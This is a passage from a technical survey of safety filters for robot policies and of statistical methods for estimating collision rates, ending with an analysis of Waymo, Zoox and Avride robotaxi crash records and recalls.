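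Their filter, AEGIS, uses a control barrier function. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure points on its surface. Software fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system perceives the obstacle accurately and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object.

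A vision-language-action model called π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs without the AEGIS filter and 68.9% with it. The filter also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into places where they hid the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Hu and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to perception. The system sometimes picked the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position. It also discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors, which can make the obstacle seem too small. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter did not protect. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports avoidance rates for AEGIS from 32% to 100% across eight scenarios.

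A filter can cause distribution shift. AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the policy's training data. The arm avoided the obstacle, but the policy then behaved erratically and did not finish the task.

### Changing the path instead of the action

*CAPE* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) works on a whole path. It uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a usable path remains. At each step, *guidance* can push the path away from obstacles. Weak guidance leaves collisions, but strong guidance can bend the path into a shape the arm cannot follow.

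CAPE applies weak guidance repeatedly. The arm carries out the first 2 points of a 32-point path, and the software adds a little noise to the rest and refines it again with new obstacle data. In a simulated scene of medium difficulty, with only a wrist camera, the arm succeeded in 76% of runs, compared with 50% when the software restarted from pure noise each time.

The policy must still be able to produce a path around the obstacle. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) trains it on detours before any obstacle appears. The method replaces the free movements in each demonstration with random arcs and leaves the grasp and release unchanged. Each arc is labelled with its bend and direction, and the policy learns to produce the arc that matches the label. In use, the software tries 32 random labels, checks the resulting paths against the obstacle, and starts along the path that overlaps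 it least. It repeats this each time it replans.

In September 2026, O'Mahoney and colleagues compared DetAug on SafeLIBERO with AEGIS, CAPE and DemoGen, which trains on demonstrations with artificial obstacles.

| Method | Completed the task without a collision | Avoided a collision but did not complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| DetAug | 52.2% | 13.2% |
| CAPE | 30.6% | 44.1% |
| AEGIS | 26.6% | 37.6% |
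| DemoGen | 20.3% | 6.0% |

CAPE avoided collisions most often, in 74.7% of runs, but more than half of those runs ended with the task unfinished. AEGIS had a similar problem. DetAug avoided collisions less often than CAPE but completed far more tasks.

All four methods used exact state information from the simulator, so the comparison does not test perception. The policy was much smaller than π0.5, which may explain why AEGIS completed fewer tasks here than in its original tests. O'Mahoney and colleagues left out about 20% of the tasks because the demonstrations contained no way to grasp or release the object without a collision. Counting those tasks as failures would lower DetAug's score to roughly 42%.

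They also tested a real arm with four kinds of obstacle, always placed to leave a path. DetAug succeeded in 35 of 40 runs, DemoGen in 32, CAPE in 14 and AEGIS in 12. The difference between DetAug and DemoGen could easily be due to chance. The corrections from CAPE and AEGIS sometimes interfered with the grasp, which DetAug does not change.

### Steering the action while the policy generates it

NUDGE, which Guo and Kavraki (2026) describe in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*, adds guidance to an existing policy and covers the whole arm. At each guided step, it estimates the finished sequence of actions, works out the arm's future positions, and measures the distance from the arm to the nearest obstacle. It represents the arm as a set of spheres, and each sphere at each future position has a cost of

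max(0, safety margin + sphere radius − distance from sphere's centre to obstacle)².

The penalty is zero when the sphere has enough room. NUDGE adds up the penalties and shifts the actions in the direction that lowers the total fastest. The policy then continues removing noise, which helps fit the correction into a movement like those it learned.

In a simulated task where the gripper had to follow the surface of an imaginary sphere, NUDGE worked better than correcting finished actions. Across 200 runs, the unguided policy succeeded without a collision in 37%. Correcting its finished actions lowered that to 25%, while NUDGE with its best setting raised it to 71.5%.

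Guo and Kavraki also put obstacles into LIBERO tasks. With one obstacle, NUDGE raised π0.5's success from 30 to 44 of 100 runs, 41 of them without contact. With three obstacles, π0.5 with NUDGE succeeded in only 13 of 100 runs. NUDGE measured the obstacles with a simulated depth camera, but the simulator labeled which points belonged to the robot, the target, the basket and the table. The test therefore did not show whether NUDGE could distinguish an obstacle from the object the robot had to pick up.

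On a real arm, NUDGE built its obstacle map from a live depth camera while an experimenter moved a foam pool noodle through the workspace. With NUDGE, the arm completed 62 of 82 trials without touching the obstacle or the container, compared with 3 of 18 when it ran without NUDGE. Guo and Kavraki attribute six of the 20 failures to NUDGE, eleven to grasping or placing, and three to lost connections. NUDGE added only about 2.5 milliseconds to each sequence of actions. It offers no formal guarantee, and it checks the arm only at separate moments, so it could miss a collision that happens between checks.

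### Filters for spills and falling objects

Distance is a poor measure of safety when the danger is a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter to keep a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. Their *world model* compresses camera images into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change after an action. A classifier, ℓ(z), learns from labelled images to give a negative score when a spill is visible. The filter then calculates

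V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all possible actions. V is negative if the robot has already failed or will fail whatever it does. In practice, the researchers train a network to approximate V. If the proposed action would bring V below a small positive threshold, the filter substitutes the action with the highest predicted V.

This can reveal danger well before the failure. In a simulated test, the filter flagged at step 14 that two blocks were certain to fall, while the classifier detected the fall only at step 28.

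The training data for the sweets contained 1,300 recordings, 150 of them with spills. The filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15 for a policy that had learned an unsafe way to lift the bag. Three of those four runs spilled a single sweet. The filter also worked on bags of a different colour, but failed with stiffer bags of another brand. Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter can prevent only outcomes its world model can predict, and that it has no formal guarantee because its learned parts can make errors.

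### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The stiffer bags would have been less of a problem if the robot had detected that its predictions no longer applied. One common test is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this test in a filter called UNISafe. It measures disagreement as the uncertainty of the networks' combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. The result is close to zero if all the networks predict the same random scatter. A high value suggests that the training data was not enough to predict what would happen.

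This assumes that networks without relevant experience will make different mistakes, which is not always true. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions stayed so similar that their disagreement never reached the warning threshold, and the car crashed.

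Software can instead check for unusual *internal features*, the numbers a network computes from its input. One method draws a boundary around the features of familiar scenes and flags anything outside it. This works only if a relevant change in the world also changes the features enough. Plaut describes tests on CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran past a coin that researchers had moved. The agent could ask a mentor to take over. Asking when networks disagreed, or when features fell outside a boundary, did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods was to ask when the policy gave even its preferred action a low probability.

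Each of these measures needs a threshold, and *conformal prediction* is one way to set it. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 99 familiar runs and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new run then has at least a 95% chance of staying at or below it, if all 100 runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. For UNISafe, this kind of calibration guarantees only that the filter will usually classify familiar movements as familiar, which would also be true if the threshold were too high to ever trigger a warning.

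Cao and Bansal calibrate a set of possible predictions instead. After each movement, their filter compares the state the world model predicted with the state it infers from the new camera image. Large errors widen the filter's range of possible next states, and it evaluates the proposed action using the worst state in that range. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed camera images, the filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any of the other filters.

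The guarantee is still weak. With the settings used for the simulated arm, it allows the error to exceed the calibrated range in up to 30% of the steps plus 17 more, or 47 steps in a run of 100. This limit holds with only 95% probability, and it applies to prediction errors rather than collisions. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter changes the robot's actions. The filter can also react only after a prediction has gone wrong.

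### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

When a robot detects something unfamiliar, slowing down is often a good first response. Slowing from 1.5 m/s to 0.75 m/s cuts the delivery robot's stopping distance from 1.05 m to 0.34 m and gives it more time to take further readings. The robot can also continue its errand if the warning was false.

A robot that stops at every warning may rarely finish its task. RAIL, an earlier filter, replaces any unsafe sequence of actions with a safe stop. In Guo and Kavraki's 200 LIBERO runs, it had exact obstacle positions and never touched an obstacle, but it completed only one task. UNISafe treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, so it often stalled in Cao and Bansal's simulated arm tests. A small change in a filter's threshold can also prevent many runs from finishing. When Nakamura and colleagues halved the permitted risk in another filter, blocks fell in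 22% of runs instead of 28%, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 4% to 70%.

A robot can also ask a person for help, as Plaut recommends, but it needs a safe way to wait for the response. If an operator takes 10 seconds to respond, a robot that keeps moving at 1.5 m/s will travel 15 m in that time. A large fleet needs enough operators to handle its requests. If 1,000 robots each ask for help once an hour and each request takes three minutes, 50 operators will be busy on average, and a snowstorm could make many robots ask at once. The operator may also be wrong, as in the Coco crash in Chicago.

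Waiting is not always safe either. Plaut models an agent that has no one to ask and can decline to act. Declining always earns a reward of zero, so the model assumes that a harmless fallback exists. A delivery robot in the middle of a road does not have one. Suppose it becomes uncertain with 2 m left to cross. It could reach the kerb in 1.3 seconds, but stopping to wait for the operator would leave it in traffic for 10 seconds. Continuing is probably safer if the way ahead is clear, but stopping is better if a person may be in front of it.

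The designer can make such dilemmas rarer by having the filter treat standing in the road as unsafe. The robot would then have to wait at the kerb until it had enough time and clear space to cross.

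## Estimating the collision rate before release

A company that has trained a policy and added a filter still has to find out how often its robot will hit something. It can estimate this in five steps:

1. Define a collision. The count depends on whether it includes scrapes, near misses and runs in which a person stepped in. Truong and colleagues, for example, counted one whenever their robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.
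2. Choose the exposure, which is the quantity to divide by: trials, hours or kilometres. A robot can lower its collisions per hour just by driving slowly, so *Driving on Memory* (2026) compares driving models by distance.
3. Choose the conditions. Places, weather and traffic should appear in the same proportions as they will in service.
4. Run a number of tests fixed in advance, without changing the policy along the way.
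5. Compute an interval, meaning the range of collision rates that fit the results reasonably well.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of a collision in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no collisions in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

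When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the *rule of three*:

p ≈ 3/n.

No collisions in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%. The rule also works for distance. To show that a robot has fewer than one collision per million kilometres, a company needs about 3 million km without a collision. At 1.5 m/s, 100 delivery robots driving day and night would take more than seven months to cover that distance. If they collide once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million km.

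When there are some failures, the *Wilson interval* is a good choice. If a fraction p̂ of n trials succeeds, its limits are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The drone of Tan and colleagues completed 11 of 12 legs without entering a cylinder, so p̂ = 0.917 and the limits are

(1.077 ± 0.224) / 1.320, or about 65% and 99%.

By the Wilson interval, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. A simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives a range of 76% to 107% for the success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval is probably still too narrow, because the 12 legs were part of one flight around the same four cylinders and were not independent.

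### Miles needed to demonstrate road safety

For cars, the most serious crashes are also the rarest. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat those rates.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
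|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row again uses the rule of three. Driving non-stop at 25 mph, 100 cars would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

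*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula, so the objection does not apply to them. The two larger figures assume tests with nearly 100 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to be close. If anything, Kalra and Paddock's calculation is optimistic, because it treats the human death rate as known and fixed, although that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013.

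Waymo had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). It drove them mostly while operating a service, and its software kept changing during that time. A company that wants evidence about a new version before releasing it has to decide how much weight to give miles driven with earlier versions.

### A collision rate that fell as the driving got worse

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, prepared three policies trained in the CARLA simulator for use in a real van. They first replaced direct steering and throttle commands with a target curvature and speed. They then replaced the simulator's perfect overhead map with one computed from a single camera. For a policy called ChatScene-SAC, the results at the end of each stage of training were:

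| Measure | Original | New controls | New controls and camera map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Average distance per episode | 320 m | 151 m | 72 m |
| Average speed | 17.1 km/h | 17.5 km/h | 14.7 km/h |
| Collisions per km | 11.3 | 16.3 | 25.7 |

The collision rate fell by 61%, but collisions per kilometre more than doubled. Huang and colleagues attribute the apparent gain largely to shorter and more cautious episodes. Dividing the collision rate by the average distance gives lower figures than the published collisions per kilometre, but these also rise, from 2.7 in the first column to 4.6 in the last. The published figures may be higher because they average the rates of individual episodes, which would give great weight to a crash in the first few metres.

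On separate test routes, even the apparent gain disappeared. The policy averaged 0.37 collisions per route before the changes and 0.40 after them, while its success rate fell from 63% to 20%. Of the 30 final test runs, 12 ended in a collision and another 12 ended when the car ran a red light. Ending a run at a red light can hide a collision that would have happened at the next junction. Developers can make this visible by reporting the distance driven and the reason each run ended.

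Collisions per kilometre can mislead too. A company could halve the figure by driving the same distance again on empty roads, so it has to set the test conditions before testing begins.

### Staging and oversampling rare events

Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving, so developers also test a real vehicle in *staged scenarios*, where they set up a hazard on a closed or controlled route. Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three scenarios with their van. The DriveVLM-RL policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when following a car, 16 of 20 when avoiding a stationary obstacle and 15 of 20 when handling a stop sign. The 95% Wilson interval for the obstacle success rate is 58% to 92%.

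At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of 20 trials with this policy and 16 of 20 with another policy, VLM-RL. Even with so few trials, that difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But all the trials took place on one day at no more than 15 km/h, and Huang and colleagues call them a proof of concept.

Staged tests use real brakes and cameras, which ties them closely to reality. But they do not show how often the hazard occurs in service. To get a collision rate, developers have to *reweight* the results:

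collisions per km = Σ (encounters of type i per km) × (chance of a collision in such an encounter).

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously once per 10,000 km. A developer simulates 1,000 such encounters, and the car collides in five of them. The estimated contribution to the collision rate is

(1/10,000) × (5/1,000) = 1 collision per 2 million km.

The car would have to drive about 10 million km to meet that many cut-ins on the road. The Wilson interval for 5 in 1,000 ranges from one collision per 4.7 million km to one per 860,000 km. This range doesn't account for error in the assumed frequency. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the collision rate is three times as high.

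Without the weights, a collision rate from dangerous scenarios does not directly show how often collisions would happen on the road. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) reports the share of simulated runs that contain a collision, but as a measure of how efficiently the software generates dangerous scenarios.

Crash records can help make the scenarios realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, whose generated crashes resemble real ones in how drivers brake beforehand and where the vehicles hit each other. This is evidence about the mix of crashes, but it does not show how many dangerous encounters occur per kilometre. Human crash records may also contain few examples of mistakes that only machines make, such as driving into a clearly visible chain.

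An event type missing from the list adds zero to the total, however risky it really is. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case does not work well because new situations keep appearing.

### Generated test worlds

A world model that generates video can produce events nobody has listed or recorded. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it through the car's actions, the scene's layout or a written prompt. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

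Waymo's announcement gives no measurement of how well outcomes in these worlds match real ones. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the British driving-technology company Wayve says early studies of its GAIA-3 model show a close match.

There is more published evidence for robot arms. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a generated world, and their scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on graphics processors. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores also followed real ones on four tasks but were slightly too high. *PolaRiS* (2025), however, reports clear ranking errors and concludes that video models need more work before they can evaluate policies across varied real tasks.

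Like the simulator correlations described earlier, these correlations are for task success rather than rare collisions. A good match may also fail to carry over to a new policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that such a policy may reach unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the generated world.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, trace part of this problem to the training data. A world model learns mostly from the actions of careful human drivers, so its predictions are least reliable for actions those drivers seldom took. They propose five levels of evidence:

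- **L0:** the video looks realistic and stays stable.
- **L1:** different actions lead to suitably different results.
- **L2:** the developer states the conditions and length of run for which the model is valid, and the model rejects tests outside them.
- **L3:** investigators can tell whether the policy or the simulator caused a failure.
- **L4:** results within the stated limits correlate with measured real results.

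A result would count as evidence of safety only at L4. When Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, the one with the better-looking video followed the car's actions less well, so realistic video is a poor reason to trust a collision rate.

Developers can also combine real and simulated tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to compute one confidence interval from a few real trials and many simulated ones. In a simple version, suppose a robot collides in 2% of 10,000 simulated runs. The developer repeats 100 of those runs in reality, and the robot collides in five of them, compared with three in simulation. Adding the difference of two percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 4%. The correction uses only 100 real trials, so it cannot establish a rate of one in a million.

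### When the test lacks the same events as the training

Suppose a developer uses the same recordings to train a policy and to build its test simulator, and the recordings contain no glass doors. The simulator then has none either, so the policy can pass every test and still drive into the first glass door it encounters after release. Running more tests in this simulator narrows the confidence interval around the estimated collision rate but does not correct the error caused by the missing doors.

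*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured a form of this circularity. Because driving datasets contain so few crashes, a model trained on them learns that dangerous situations end without a crash. The researchers gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, an image from shortly before each of 100 real crashes, together with the path the car then took. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the other videos, the car often left the given path or never reached the other vehicle, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

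A third model, which had also trained on accident videos, generated the collision in 86% of cases. It generated false collisions in 8% of similar dashcam clips without a crash, and in at most 1% of clips from an ordinary driving dataset. The 86% rate may be lower for crashes from other sources, because the test crashes came from the same collection as the accident videos used in training.

The researchers then staged six crossings with a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, while a person drove a van. They used each model to help choose between braking and driving on at 30 moments after the dummy had started to cross. The model trained on accidents led to braking every time, but Vista did so only 30% of the time. At 30 moments before the crossing, the accident-trained model led to unnecessary braking three times and Vista never did, so a developer who tested only normal driving would have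 preferred Vista.

Even the better model could not supply a collision rate directly. If it detects 86% of real collisions and invents one in 1% of safe scenes, then

reported rate = 0.86p + 0.01(1 − p),

where p is the true rate. If p is one in 1,000, the reported rate is about 1.1%, or 11 times too high. A model that detected 9% and invented none would report a rate 11 times too low. Breaking the circle requires evidence from outside the training data, such as crash videos from other sources or staged tests with the real vehicle.

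### Guarantees for new environments

Anirudha Majumdar's group at Princeton University has derived limits on how often a learned policy will fail in new environments. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) assumes that training environments are independent random samples from a distribution D, which can be unknown, and that future environments come from the same D.

The method produces a probability distribution P over policies, and the robot uses a policy drawn from it. Before using any training environments, the designer chooses a starting distribution P₀. With N sampled environments, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

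average collision rate in new environments ≤ average rate in the sample + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) ).

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P from P₀. The limit rises as this term grows, because a policy's score on a sample is weaker evidence the more closely the policy fits that sample. A larger sample lowers the limit.

Majumdar and colleagues tested a simulated wheeled robot among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. They used a tighter version of the formula with δ = 0.01, then estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 more environments.

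| Training environments | Guaranteed maximum collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The limits held and were fairly close, but collision rates this high would be unacceptable on a pavement. Even with the tighter formula, guaranteeing less than one collision per million environments would require at least 13.5 million sampled environments with no collisions in any of them. In Princeton Engineering's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory*, Majumdar said that for a drone in a real environment, even "95% probably isn't good enough".

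The group also flew a small real drone between cardboard cylinders. It had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% and avoided every obstacle in 18 of 20 flights. The Wilson interval is 70% to 97%, so the flights are consistent with the guarantee but don't test it very precisely. The drone used a simulated depth sensor, so the flights did not test whether it could detect real obstacles.

The guarantee holds only if future environments come from D, because the proof compares a sample with the distribution it came from. Suppose a robot trains in 1,000 random corridors from buildings without glass doors, and the theorem guarantees a collision rate of at most 12%. If the robot then moves to a building where half the corridors have glass doors that it cannot detect, it may crash in half of them. This would not contradict the theorem, because the new corridors do not come from D.

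Majumdar and colleagues extended the method to new distributions D′ within a chosen distance of D, measured by KL(D′‖D). In one test, the average obstacle radius grew by 11 cm. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with 93.0% for a policy trained and used on the original distribution. The estimated true success rate with the larger obstacles was 91.8%.

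This extension covers familiar things that become more or less common, but not things that D never produces. If D′ contains glass doors and D gives them zero probability, KL(D′‖D) is infinite and there is no guarantee. The designer also has to choose the permitted distance without knowing how far next year's streets will differ from this year's. A delivery company can come closer to meeting the original assumption by choosing its test streets at random from the area where the robots will work and keeping the robots inside it. It would need a new sample when the season, the traffic or the robots' hardware changes.

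## How robotaxis have applied the rule on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the company estimates human drivers would have had over that distance, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But Waymo recalled its software at least four times in 2026, three of them after cars had driven into flooded or closed lanes.

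### The crash record

The comparison covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it counts crashes no matter who caused them. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives rates of 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate. If the crashes are independent, the 95% interval for Waymo's count is 157 to 212, which means a reduction of 79% to 85%.

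For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Because the count is so small, the interval is wider, from 85% to 99%. Neither interval includes error in the human benchmark rate, which is treated as exact.

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police reports and mileage in the areas where it operates, and adjusts it for location and type of road. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, used the same kinds of data and split the crashes into eleven types. People often don't report minor crashes, but Waymo has to report all of its own, so the company applies a 32% correction to the human figure for injury crashes. Without the correction, Waymo would still have had about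 75% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

The comparison leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow. It also cannot account for every difference between the two groups, such as the time of day they drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. Its independent analysis, published in July 2026, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo figure corresponds to about 64 crashes, so the 68% reduction has an uncertainty interval of roughly 60% to 76%. In Austin the robotaxis' crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but there were so few crashes that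 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Critics object mainly that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars also have (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). If a fleet of new cars with human drivers had half the benchmark's rate of injury crashes, or 1.17 per million km, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than that fleet's, compared with 82% lower than the benchmark. Emergency braking would have to prevent more than four in five injury crashes to account for the whole advantage.

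Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall statistics can serve as public relations that play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, accepts that robotaxis are safer on a limited scale but considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion.

Raw crash counts are a poor alternative. Infobae also gives a federal figure of 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but that count includes any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in 43% of Waymo's collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counts also grow with the fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) explains that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled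 in 2025 while the crash rate per million miles was falling.

Deaths are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's threshold was 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven almost that far. But its record includes at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another driver struck the rider and fled. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

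### How a safer fleet can make stranger mistakes

An average gives most weight to common situations. Intersection crashes account for 390 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided. Software that never gets drunk, tired or distracted can prevent many of these and still handle rare situations badly.

A robotaxi can be far more likely than a human driver to make a particular mistake with little effect on its overall crash rate. Suppose a robotaxi passes a closed road once per 1,000 km and enters one in every 1,000 it passes, while a human driver enters only one in a million. The robotaxi is then 1,000 times as likely to make this mistake. If one entry in 50 injures somebody, this adds one injury crash per 50 million km, or 0.02 per million km. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.42 to 0.44 injury crashes per million km, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

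Such failures are even harder to find in the record because the published comparison leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened. It also counts injuries, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the total.

Robotaxis also share their software, so many cars can make the same mistake. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day.

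In slides from February 2026, NHTSA (2026) classified 144 frontal crashes of automated vehicles that involved no other driver. It coded 77% as "stationary object / other", 15% as a pedestrian or animal and 8% as a parked vehicle. The objects included fallen debris, chains, cables and automatic gate arms, similar to the barriers in Waymo's 2025 recall. These percentages describe the mix of crashes, not how often they happen. A safety driver was in control in 17 of the 144 crashes.

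### Hazards the cars detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the water swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

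The car detected the flood and slowed, which was a sensible first response. It should then have stopped unless further readings showed that the road was passable, but it kept going. The filing leaves the cause field blank, so it does not show whether the software underestimated the depth, gave too little weight to the danger or had no suitable rule for stopping.

On 8 May, another Waymo car stopped at an intersection when one of the officers directing traffic by hand signalled it to wait. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car pulled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

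A person in that position would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the order still applied. In the formal model's terms, the car's belief should still have included the officer and the order after the officer disappeared from its observations. Uber's software in the Tempe crash also lost useful history when it reclassified the pedestrian. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

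Waymo's software had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had already updated its cars by then. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining came after the update. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

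### A hazard the software may have missed

Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis in July 2026 because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the one event behind the recall. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car approached a fire that firefighters had not yet marked off with cones. Heavy smoke hid the scene. The car entered it, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided the car back out, and emergency crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

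The rule is hard to apply to smoke. A car can drive through smoke without damage, so treating it as a wall would cause needless stops. But a cautious driver slows or stops because the smoke may hide people or hoses. The recall filing leaves the cause field blank and does not identify which sensor or part of the software failed.

Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires and then released new software on 15 July. The company found no other such event in its records. One event is too few to estimate how often the problem occurred before the update, so a few months without another cannot show that the update worked. Fire scenes are also part of a wider problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that in the week before the recall, the head of NHTSA warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering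 with emergency crews.

### Avride's collisions with stationary objects

Avride now supplies cars for Uber's robotaxi service in Dallas. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The agency's summary, *PE26003 Open Resume*, lists three kinds of driving in question: changing lanes, responding to vehicles ahead, and responding to stationary objects that partly block the lane.

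In one case, a car driving itself at 17 mph hit a stationary dumpster at the side of a Dallas street. The right side of the car touched the left side of the dumpster, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The report does not include the cause, but a glancing contact could mean that the software misjudged the dumpster's position, planned too little clearance or failed to follow its planned path.

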